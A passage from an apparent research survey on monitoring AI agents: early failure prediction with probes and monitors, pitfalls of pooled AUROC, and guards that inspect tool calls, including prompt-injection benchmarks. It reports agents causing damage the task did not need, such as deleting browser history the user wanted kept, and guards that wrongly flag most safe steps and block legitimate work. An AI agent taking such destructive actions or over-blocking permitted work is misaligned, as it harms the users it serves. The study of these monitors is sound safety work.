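Six gates did better than one in every case, mainly because the best round for a decision differs between models and environments. These results combine the probe with the visible signs, but the probe alone did about as well. In the simulated household ALFWorld, which was harder for these models, the savings at the 95% target were only 10.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 runs there, too few to set strict thresholds safely. All the savings were measured by replaying recorded runs, so the effect on time and cost in a live system is unknown.

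### How many successful runs a guarantee needs

Ruan and colleagues set each gate's threshold with the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact bound for counts of successes and failures. Suppose 100 successful runs reach a gate and 98 of them pass. The true pass rate could be lower than 98% if the sample was lucky. The bound is the lowest true rate that would give at least a 5% chance of seeing 98 or more passes, which is about 93.8%, so this gate would not meet a 95% requirement. With 99 passes, the bound would be 95.3%, which is high enough. A gate with too few successful runs to meet its requirement doesn't stop any runs.

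A bound on each gate does not guarantee the recall of all six together, and a search through thousands of combinations may pick one that did well by luck. For a formal guarantee, the developer has to freeze the chosen gates and test them once on new runs. The best possible result is that all n successful runs in this test pass. If the true recall were ρ, this would happen with probability ρⁿ. To rule out a recall below ρ with 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05, so

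n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln ρ

| Recall to guarantee | Successful runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |

Even with a perfect probe, a 99% guarantee requires 299 successful runs. An agent that succeeds a third of the time would have to make about 900 runs to produce that many. If the gates stopped one successful run during the test, the guarantee would require 473 successes.

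The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together, so 299 successes on a few dozen tasks would support a weaker guarantee than 299 successes on different tasks. The savings in the earlier table come from using the 2-point margin without this final test. In repeats of the TextCraft experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B on 20 random splits of the data, recall fell below the target on one to four splits, depending on the target.

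### Path switching in research tasks

*Last Step Matters* reached a much less optimistic conclusion. Its agents, built on five models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, used up to 80 tool calls to find obscure facts on the web or answer expert-level questions. At each step, the study recorded the agent's stated confidence and several measures based on token probabilities. None of these signals had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the runs, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. At the last step, the mean AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85. Training classifiers on several signals together did not improve the early predictions.

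The study attributes much of this pattern to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and tries another. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador:

| Step | What the agent did | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
| 2 | Repeated the search in other words | 65% |
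| 3 | Switched to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Combined the two clues | 55% |
| 5 | Opened a page about Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Checked the school's Nobel laureates | 90% |
| 7 | Confirmed the answer | 95% |

Confidence fell during the first four steps because those searches were going badly. A monitor that stopped the run at 55% would have ended it one step before the agent found the right person.

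On BrowseComp, the benchmark this question comes from, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and runs averaged 8.5 switches. The true numbers are probably higher, because the software counted switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and missed about a quarter of the ones people identified.

Harder tasks could cause both more switching and poorer predictions, so the researchers also compared runs on tasks of similar difficulty. For GLM-4.7 on hard BrowseComp tasks, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.49 just before the last switch and 0.74 five steps after it. It rose similarly on easier tasks. These results support the explanation but don't provide an earlier warning, since nobody can tell during a run whether a switch is the last.

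The early results may be weak partly because of the question put to the agents. Under the main prompt, they estimated how likely the next step was to find useful information, not how likely the task was to succeed. However, in a check with one model on two benchmarks, two other prompts about eventual success produced the same late rise. Kaddour and colleagues had also found that confidence during coding tasks fell about equally in successful and failed runs.

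Early predictions were better in command-line tasks, where AUROC halfway through the run was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Agents switched less often there, possibly because their commands change files, which makes it harder to start again. In research tasks, stated confidence also didn't reflect some of the available evidence. A separate model that checked GLM-4.7's runs for repeated failed searches had an AUROC of 0.68 halfway through, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence.

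### Hard tasks and bad runs

A high AUROC early in a run may reflect the difficulty of the task more than the progress of the run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times. Suppose a predictor never looks at the runs and simply gives every run the failure rate of its task:

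| Task | Successful runs | Failed runs | Predicted risk for every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10914 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| django-10973 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

The 10 failures and 10 successes make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the failure comes from the easy task and the success from the hard one, so the ranking is wrong. The other 18 pairs are ties between two runs of the same task, and each counts as half a correct pair. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, because the predictor can tell which task is harder. The within-task AUROC uses only the 18 ties, so it is 0.50, which means the predictor is no better than chance at telling which attempt at a task will fail.

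In general, pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison:

A(pooled) = w × A(within) + (1 − w) × A(cross)

Here A(within) is the AUROC over pairs from the same task, A(cross) is the AUROC over pairs from different tasks, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. If task u has Fᵤ failed runs and Sᵤ successful ones, then

w = Σ FᵤSᵤ / (Σ Fᵤ × Σ Sᵤ)

When the data include several models, the researchers count each combination of a model and a task separately.

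In the Django example, w is 0.18. In a benchmark with 500 tasks, half like the first task and half like the second, w would be only 0.0007. A perfect ranking within every task would then raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004 if the other comparisons stayed the same. In all the main datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs also came from different tasks or different models.

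*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) had found the same problem in models solving mathematics questions without tools. A probe that read a model's hidden state after four tokens of reasoning had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but its AUROC within a question was 0.496. A score based on the question's difficulty, without access to the reasoning, reached 0.873 on a large public dataset. Bulut also points out that a benchmark with one attempt per question has no within-question pairs, so its pooled AUROC can't show whether a predictor has learned anything about the attempt.

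Within-task AUROC still measures only ranking. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, 2026) proposes a score that also rewards accurate probabilities of success at every step of a run.

### Early predictions within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied the within-task test to about 160,000 recorded runs, most of them attempts to fix software bugs. They tested simple predictors of their own and two published methods with strong reported results.

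*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes benchmarks cheaper by stopping runs early. It trains two classifiers, one to predict success and the other to predict failure, on features such as the number of edits, the errors so far and the text of the task. A run stops as soon as either classifier is confident enough. On three benchmarks, this removed 13% to 26% of the steps, and 89% to 97% of the predicted outcomes were right. The classifiers learned from other agents' runs of the same tasks, which is reasonable for a benchmark that many agents attempt, but a deployed agent usually faces new tasks.

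The other method maps the agent's behavior from its runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives each type of action, such as searching or editing, one state in the map and records how often each type follows another. An unusual sequence of actions can then be a sign of failure. The method's AUROC was as high as 0.94, but this figure is for complete runs, so it does not show how well the method predicts failure early in a run.

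| Predictor and data | Point in the run | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's failure rate, SWE-agent runs | Before the start | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Visible behavior, SWE-agent runs | After 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Visible behavior, SWE-agent runs | After 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Visible behavior, SWE-agent runs | After 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| *Automata from Agent Traces*, SWE-agent runs | After 1 turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
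| *EarlyEval*, SWE-rebench runs | Before the start | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| *EarlyEval*, SWE-rebench runs | At the end | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

SWE-agent is software that lets a model edit code and run commands, and SWE-rebench is a large collection of coding tasks. After one step, the *EarlyEval* classifiers had a within-task AUROC between 0.49 and 0.52, so their predictions of which attempts at a task would fail were close to chance.

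The closest test of Ruan and colleagues' approach used linear probes on two open models that had each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times. The probes read the hidden state after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Their average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The experiment on Laguna-XS.2 was precise enough to rule out an AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal. The hidden states did contain information about the task, since a probe could identify the agent's project almost perfectly.

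The researchers also found a flaw in tests that measure progress as a share of the completed run. The *Automata* method had an AUROC of 0.63 when it made its prediction a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 when it predicted after a fixed number of turns, with a similar amount of evidence. A quarter of a long run contains more turns than a quarter of a short one, so the first test reveals the run's final length, which nobody knows while the agent is working. *Last Step Matters* also measured progress this way, so its early results may not match what a live monitor would achieve.

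### Longer runs and stronger models

Run-specific evidence can appear later. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Both figures cover the same runs, so the rise did not come from short runs dropping out. But for Qwen3-Coder-480B, the large model in the SWE-rebench data, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20.

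Failures may be harder to predict in stronger models. Across 17 models in a third dataset, within-task AUROC tended to fall as the models' ability rose. It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These individual values are uncertain because the dataset has only 1,000 within-task pairs, or about 60 per model. In the larger SWE-agent dataset, AUROC after ten turns was also higher for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (0.636) than for a 405-billion-parameter one (0.569). One possible reason is that a strong agent's failed attempt can look much like a successful one, without the obvious errors a weak agent may make, such as repeating an invalid command.

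A monitor that waits longer before raising an alarm can be useful. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. It is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to predict failure from the task and the agent's last eight steps. Its training included pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at similar stages, which taught it not to rely only on the task's difficulty. It also learned to estimate how many of the tests for the bug the agent's code already passed.

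The researchers tested the monitor on four coding agents, at a threshold meant to stop 5% of the runs that would succeed. The monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens, while a rule based only on the number of steps saved 10.0% to 12.0%. For Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor caught 30.5% of the failing runs and the step rule caught 19.8%. The text of the run therefore gave the monitor some information beyond the number of steps. The monitor also reads the task, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that information is about the task's difficulty and how much is about the particular run.

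### Failures that come from a weak model

When a benchmark includes several agents, a predictor can also score well by recognising which model produced a run. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, tested this on runs by seven models that each attempted the same 500 coding tasks once. The predictors' input was the run up to its twentieth step, without the task description or the model's name.

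The predictors' pooled AUROC was about 0.62, while a difficulty score based only on how often 16 other models had failed the task reached 0.92. For pairs of runs by different models on the same task, the predictors' AUROC was about 0.61, while the models' overall failure rates alone reached 0.72. When the weaker model succeeded and the stronger one failed, the predictors ranked only 42% of pairs correctly, which suggests that they mostly detected the weaker model's usual behavior.

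Shi and Assunção then added the predictors' scores to a combination of task difficulty and model identity. In all 18 versions of the test, the change in pooled AUROC was small enough to count as zero under a limit they had set in advance (0.02 either way). Because the decomposition shows that pooled AUROC is insensitive to comparisons within a task, they also tested whether the scores helped identify which models had failed a given task, and found that the scores did not help.

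A second attempt makes sense after a bad run, a stronger model may help when the current one is weak, and a task that every model fails may need a person. In a separate dataset of repeated runs by two Llama models, differences between attempts by the same model at the same task accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes. Task difficulty accounted for 53%, and some models being better at certain tasks accounted for less than 5%. Bad runs are therefore common, but much of the variation between attempts may come from chance events late in a run, which can't be predicted from its first steps.

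An alarm that mostly identifies hard tasks is a poor guide to which runs to retry. In an example from Shi and Assunção, half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. Nine in ten failures occur on hard tasks, where another attempt will probably fail too. A difficulty score flags these failures but misses the failed runs on easy tasks, where a retry would usually succeed.

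Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They used a looser threshold, meant to stop 25% of the runs that would succeed, and restarted Qwen3.6-27B from scratch after each alarm. Its success rate rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new attempt could also inspect and reuse the stopped run's code changes, the success rate reached 71.8%, but the agent used 44% more tokens than normal. Most of the gain therefore came from saving useful work.

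### How accurate an early warning must be

Stopping a run frees tokens for other work, but a false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded and wastes the tokens already used on it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this trade-off by replaying recorded runs of Laguna-XS.2 on 250 tasks. Each policy had a fixed number of tokens to solve as many different tasks as possible.

The best policies chose tasks by the estimated chance of success per token. Adding the *Automata* monitor, which could stop a run after five turns, did not help. With it, these policies solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks on average, depending on the budget, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Policies that stopped runs without choosing tasks carefully solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than those that relied on careful choice alone.

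The researchers then simulated monitors of different quality. Early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. If the simulated monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, it needed an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00 to help. On the SWE-rebench data, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens. A small budget is probably best used on easy tasks, where there are few failing runs to stop.

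These thresholds apply to an agent that has many tasks to choose from and can attempt each one repeatedly. A company whose agent must attempt every customer's request once may instead accept losing a few successes in return for lower costs, the trade that Ruan and colleagues measured.

### Comparing the two sides

The evidence against early prediction does not directly refute Ruan and colleagues, who read the hidden states of small models in short simulated tasks. *Last Step Matters* tested much larger models in long research tasks and did not use probes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used probes on larger models doing software work. They scored the probes within tasks, while Ruan and colleagues' AUROC pools different tasks.

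A direct comparison would be fairly easy, because Ruan and colleagues recorded eight runs of each TextCraft task and four of each WebShop task, which would allow a within-task AUROC to be computed for every round. If the AUROC for the first round of TextCraft fell from 0.86 to about 0.50, the probe would mainly have detected difficult recipes. If it stayed high, the hidden states would contain an early sign of a bad run that the coding studies did not find.

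The existing results give some support to both explanations. After one round of TextCraft, the agent has written a single action, so its hidden state can contain mostly information about the task. The rise from 0.59 to 0.90 for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop is harder to explain this way, since the task stays the same from round to round. The probe may have detected runs that were going wrong, but it may also have detected difficulty that became apparent only when the agent saw the search results. Ruan and colleagues used small models, and the coding data suggest that bad runs are easiest to recognise in weaker models.

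The token savings do not depend on which explanation is right. If an agent always fails a certain recipe, stopping its run early saves tokens even if the probe recognises only the recipe. But a predictor that read only the task could save more by preventing the run from starting. Ruan and colleagues compared their probes with signs from the agent's behavior, not with such a predictor, so it is unclear how much the agent's first actions improved the predictions.

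The weak results in *Last Step Matters* are also for pooled AUROC, which rewards a predictor for recognising hard tasks. An AUROC of 0.60 halfway through a run means that the agents' confidence contained little usable information even about difficulty. Signals other than confidence may work better, as the separate model that looked for repeated failed searches suggests. On current evidence, though, a monitor is unlikely to recognise a capable agent's bad run in its first few steps.

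All these predictors were trained on task outcomes. Stopping a run prevents any harm its later steps would have caused, but none of the studies tested whether the stopped runs were the ones that would have caused harm.

### Using task difficulty before a run starts

A difficulty estimate can't identify a bad run, but it can help a developer decide whether to start a task and how much computation to spend on it. Researchers often estimate difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends on the gap between an agent's ability a and a task's difficulty b:

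P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The agent's chance of success is 50% when its ability equals the task's difficulty and about 88% when its ability is 2 units higher. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats ability as the sum of one part for the model and one for the software around it, which makes it possible to predict results for a new combination of the two.

The method estimates the difficulty of a task that no agent has attempted, using features such as the problem statement and the state of the code. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.841 on new coding tasks, or 0.786 with the problem statement alone. The full method also uses the reference solution and its tests, which a developer would not have for a real request, so 0.786 is closer to what a developer could expect in practice. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies the same idea to 17 benchmarks,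 including tasks other than coding.

Choosing tasks by difficulty made a large difference in the replays. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 53 of 500 tasks when it attempted them in rotation. It solved about 167 when it started with the tasks that Laguna-XS.2 had solved most often relative to the number of tokens they were expected to take. A policy that used the model's true success rates solved 173. The comparison favors the policies that choose tasks, because they used each task's average token count from the complete records.

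Difficulty estimates do not always transfer between agents. The success rates of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2 on the same tasks had a correlation of 0.86, so one model's record was a good guide to the other's. But on the SWE-rebench data, Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 46 tasks when the policy that chose its tasks used estimates from the records of older Llama models, and 52 when the policy started with no information and learned from its own attempts. A developer who changes models should check old estimates against a few new runs before using them to turn tasks away.

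## Tests of separate checks on a proposed action

Once an agent has written a tool call, a guard can inspect the exact command before the application runs it. The guard can therefore check for specific errors, such as deleting the wrong folder, that an estimate of the task's difficulty can't identify. The simplest guards apply fixed rules. Others use a second language model to judge the call or predict its consequences, or run the call on a copy of the system. These checks differ in accuracy, cost, and how much information they have about the system that the call will change.

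### Checking commands with fixed rules

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested three checks on shell commands, the typed instructions an agent gives to a command line. None of the checks runs the command or needs a language model.

1. The syntax check passes the command to the shell's own parser, which reports errors such as an unclosed quotation mark.
2. The binary check looks for the program that the command names, and fails if nobody has installed it.
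3. The flag check compares the command's options, or flags, with a list that software extracts from the program's help text and manual.

The benchmark contains 9,930 commands for 482 programs. The valid commands come from a public collection of human-written examples, and Althoubi altered valid commands to create equal numbers of four kinds of error.

| Type of command | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
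| Names a program that does not exist | 1,986 | 100% |
| Has malformed syntax | 1,986 | 100% |
| Has an invalid long flag, such as `--example` | 1,986 | 91.6% |
| Has an invalid short flag, such as `-x` | 1,986 | 91.6% |
| Valid | 1,986 | 10.0% |

Together, the checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands. The syntax and binary checks raised no false alarms, while the flag check raised 198 by rejecting real flags that the software had failed to extract from the help text. For example, the search program `grep` accepts the British spelling `--colour`, but a list built from its help text may contain only `--color`.

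Some flags have several letters after a single dash, and it is often unclear whether they are one flag or several combined. When the flag check ignored these, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and the detection rate stayed the same. But none of the artificial errors had this form, so the test could not have shown a drop in detection. Althoubi recommends blocking commands that fail the syntax or binary check and only warning the agent about suspicious flags. The checks typically take about 2.5 milliseconds per command.

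The detection rate depends on the mix of errors in the benchmark, which may differ from the mix real agents make. The only commands from a real model were 42 valid ones written by a Claude model. Invalid commands made up 80% of the benchmark, but if they made up 1% of an agent's commands, only about 12% of the alarms would be correct, even at the lower false alarm rate.

Many of these errors would do little harm even without a check. A command that names a missing program normally produces an error message and changes nothing, so catching it in advance saves the agent only one step. Errors that produce no message are more dangerous.

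### Edits that fail silently

Althoubi calls an error silent if the action takes effect in the wrong way and nothing reports a problem. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52. Before the edit runs, another program adds a line near the top. The code the agent meant to replace is now on lines 41 to 53, so the edit starts one line too early and leaves the last line of the old code in place. The software reports success because lines 40 to 52 exist.

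To measure how often this happens, Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and determined the correct result of each edit in advance. Althoubi then simulated small changes to the files, such as an added line or different indentation, and applied the edits in several formats.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correct result | Wrong result without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
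| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, which quotes nearby lines | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

When code had shifted by only one line, edits that located it by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files. If an edit quotes the old code instead, the software can compare the quote with the file and stop the edit if they don't match, and the agent can then read the file again. Identifying a function by name is less reliable than quoting it, because two functions can have the same name. This caused 12.7% of edits by function name to replace the wrong function, even in unchanged files.

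The zeros in the table also depend on refusing an edit when the quoted code appears more than once. When the software used the first match instead, about 2% of the edits silently went to the wrong place. Approximate matching was much riskier for edits with several parts, 39% of which went wrong silently.

Althoubi's own method, Robust-Apply, first looks for a single exact match, allowing for differences in spacing. If there is none, it accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next best candidate. Otherwise it refuses the edit. Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching, so the agent would have to retry more often.

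Preventing silent errors matters more because agents often fail to notice them afterwards. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this by introducing faults into the tools of six models as they worked on 24 tasks. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without an introduced fault, so the silent faults raised the rate by only 32 percentage points.

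Prompting the agent to check every result did not improve detection. Reasoning models noticed problems less often than ordinary models from the same families, although they changed their plans more often. The silent faults changed only the value the agent received, not the underlying data, so the experiment is indirect evidence of whether an agent would notice its own misplaced edit.

Fixed rules can check whether a command is valid and whether an edit will reach the intended code, but not whether the user wanted the change.

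### Inferring the task from the agent's behavior

One way to check the purpose of an action is to ask a second model what the agent seems to be doing. Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *InferAct*, developed an early version for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as clicking "Buy Now". The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads the agent's actions and their results, and lists the tasks that the agent is most likely to be carrying out. Software first removes the agent's written thoughts, because these often repeat the user's request and would give away the answer.
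2. The model receives this list with the user's real request added, and estimates the probability that the actions fulfill each one.
3. If the probability for the real request is low, the system alerts a person before the action runs.

In one example, the user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, and the agent was about to buy custom-cut shades. The inferred tasks all concerned custom shades, and the model gave the user's request a probability of zero. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because one purchase can fulfill several requests. For example, buying a grey bench with metal legs also fulfills a request for any bench.

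Fang and colleagues compared InferAct with asking GPT-4 Turbo whether the agent's work was correct. InferAct's F1 score was 28.9% higher in the simulated shop and 8.6% higher in the simulated household. On factual questions, InferAct had little or no advantage over asking the model to rate each step. All these scores use the threshold that worked best on the results, which a developer would not know in advance.

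InferAct detects mismatches between the request and the agent's behavior, so it would miss the harm when an agent carries out a damaging request exactly, as with the audit records in `logs/`.

### False alarms from guards that judge every step

More recent guards check whether each tool call is safe. Some commercial agents include such a guard, along with prompts for the user to approve an action. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Bench, a benchmark for these guards. For each step, the guard receives the user's request, the earlier actions and results, the proposed call and the tool descriptions. The researchers labelled steps as safe, controversial or unsafe, using separate rules for each data source.

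The unsafe steps in TS-Bench come from malicious requests or from prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has planted in something the agent reads. The detection rates are therefore only weak evidence of how well guards catch ordinary mistakes. The benchmark also shows how often guards would stop legitimate work. The table covers 1,220 steps from simulated banking, travel and office tasks, 868 of them safe. The false alarm rates are calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

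| Guard | Unsafe steps caught | Safe steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% |
| ShieldAgent | 97% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 25% |
| TS-Guard | 89% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 4% |

The researchers trained TS-Guard, a model with 7 billion parameters, to check proposed actions. GPT-4o caught every unsafe step but flagged most of the safe ones too. Many guards reacted to an injection anywhere in the record of the run, even when the proposed call was unrelated to it.

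A guard's effect on useful work also depends on what happens after an alarm. Without a guard, an agent built on GPT-4o completed 27% of its legitimate tasks while under attack. This fell to 21% when an alarm from TS-Guard ended the run, but rose to 43% when the agent instead received the guard's explanation and could continue. For an agent built on Qwen2.5-14B, the explanation only brought the rate back to about 43%, the same as without a guard. The gain for GPT-4o probably came from keeping the agent away from the attacker's instructions, so it may not carry over to runs without an attack.

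A guard can also raise false alarms because it has learned to associate certain tools with danger. If most of its training examples of deletion are unsafe, it may flag every deletion. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with matched examples. Its software generates an unsafe run, keeps the steps before the dangerous action, and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent declines the action and one in which it finds a safe way to continue. The software also generates a harmless run that uses the same tools. Adding these harmless runs to the training data raised F1 from 69.2 to 75.2 on the part of TS-Bench that covers malicious requests.

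After the first stage of training, StepGuard classified 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight during training to whichever group had the lower accuracy. Accuracy fell to 86.4% on unsafe examples and rose to 78.4% on safe ones, so the guard still flagged about one safe example in five.

StepGuard reduced completion of legitimate tasks much more on some benchmarks than on others. On two sets of simulated office and everyday tasks, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by an average of 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, which tests agents with harmful requests and similar harmless ones, completion of the harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

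### Harmless requests in risky situations

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about accidental harm. Nobody attacks the agent, the user's request is harmless, and the danger comes from the state of the computer. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser. The researchers added visits to other sites, so an agent that clears the entire history completes the task but destroys records the user wanted to keep.

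The first test of the guards used 324 single actions. Each guard received the user's request, a screenshot, a text description of the screen and the proposed action. People with the same information had labelled each action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. An action was unsafe if it could have a serious side effect that the task did not require, such as changing the wrong file or exposing data.

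Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best guard, with 79.9% accuracy. Its precision and F1 scores imply that it let through about 96% of the allowed actions and blocked about 90% of the others, though it sometimes confused unsafe actions with unrelated ones. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right 63.3% and 60.2% of the time. DeAction, a guard built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 84% accurate on its developers' own benchmark but 58% accurate on this one, so a guard's results on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

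All the guards did much worse on the 58 actions from tasks with added hazards such as the extra browser history. Gemini was right on only 50% of these actions, whereas a guard that allowed everything would have been right on 53%, because people had labelled 31 of them as allowed. Much of the high overall score therefore came from easier cases, such as actions that plainly belonged to another task.

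The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 45 of the hazardous tasks, with and without the Gemini guard. When the guard blocked an action, the agent received an explanation and could try again up to twice. Software checked the final state of the computer to determine whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had caused damage.

| Outcome | Without the guard | With the guard |
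|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Task completed with damage | 17 | 15 |
| Run stopped after repeated blocks | – | 2 |

The guard made one damaging run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. With so few tasks, a difference of two damaging runs could be chance. The damage rate is higher than in ordinary use because the researchers made the unsafe method look easier than the safe one. The agent did worst on tasks in which it could overwrite or delete something it should have kept.

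Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that the hazards that mislead an agent are also hard for a guard to recognise. Neither the request to clear the history nor the click that clears everything shows whether the browser contains other records, so a guard has to work out what the click would remove.

### Predicting the consequences of an action

Some guards try to do this with a world model, which predicts how an action will change the agent's surroundings. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, use a language model for the predictions. In their example, an agent setting up a programming project finds that the computer has the wrong version of Python and proposes changing the version that the whole operating system uses. This would make the project run, but other programs depend on the old version, and repairing them might require reinstalling the system.

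SafePred handles a proposed action as follows:

1. Before the task, a language model turns written safety rules into a list and merges duplicates. It also adds a general rule against actions that lead away from the user's goal.
2. The agent proposes an action. The world model receives it along with the user's request, the current screen, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
3. The world model predicts the immediate result in words. In the Python example, it might predict that the new version will install and the project will start.
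4. It also predicts the effect on the rest of the task, including any obstacle that would be hard to reverse. Here it should predict that system programs will stop working.
5. The world model lists the rules that these consequences would break, and a formula turns the list into a risk score.
6. If the score is below a threshold, the action runs. If not, the agent receives an explanation and revises both its action and its plan. It might now create a virtual environment, a separate Python installation for that project alone.

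Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks that includes both attacks and the agent's own mistakes. With SafePred, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules rose from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed rose from 22% to 35%. With a guard that judged actions without predicting later consequences, the agent followed the rules in 93% of tasks and completed 24%. A language model judged both rule-following and completion.

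The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm is weaker. The percentages imply that 44 of the 100 tasks involved delayed risks, and that the agent followed the rules in 41 of these without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper gives a success rate of 35% for these tasks, but this is the figure for all 100 tasks. Subtracting the tasks with immediate risks leaves 11 successes out of 44, one more than without a guard.

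In a test of guards on single recorded steps, SafePred was 90.6% accurate and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe steps. A general safety classifier was 89.4% accurate and wrongly flagged 2.5%, so predicting consequences gave little advantage on that test.

### Whether the predictions improve decisions

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach with newer models. Each model acted as both the agent and the world model. The guard checked eligible actions and blocked those with a high predicted risk. The table gives each result first without the guard, then with it. Computer tasks are scored from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the share of simulated household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

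| Model | Safety score, computer tasks | Completion score, computer tasks | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 85.1 | 83.6, 82.4 | 23.0%, 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2 | 20.4%, 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 74.5 | 85.7, 77.3 | 28.3%, 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5, 78.3 | 89.8, 85.2 | 27.5%, 26.0% |

The guard made all four agents safer on computer tasks, but two of them completed noticeably less work. On household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited. The guard also multiplied the tokens used per task by 6.3 on computer tasks and by 3.2 on household tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026) also identifies the computation needed to predict every action as a weakness of guards that use language models.

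The results are mixed partly because predictions become less reliable further ahead. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs, and several missed many more risky actions when they had to predict beyond the next step. Their overall accuracy often stayed fairly high because most actions were safe.

The safety gains also don't prove that the agents used the predictions. Replacing the content of the predictions with irrelevant text raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered its completion score by 10.5. When the researchers inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 and the completion score dropped to 13.7. An agent that accomplishes very little has few chances to break a rule, so a guard's safety score is hard to interpret without the agent's completion score.

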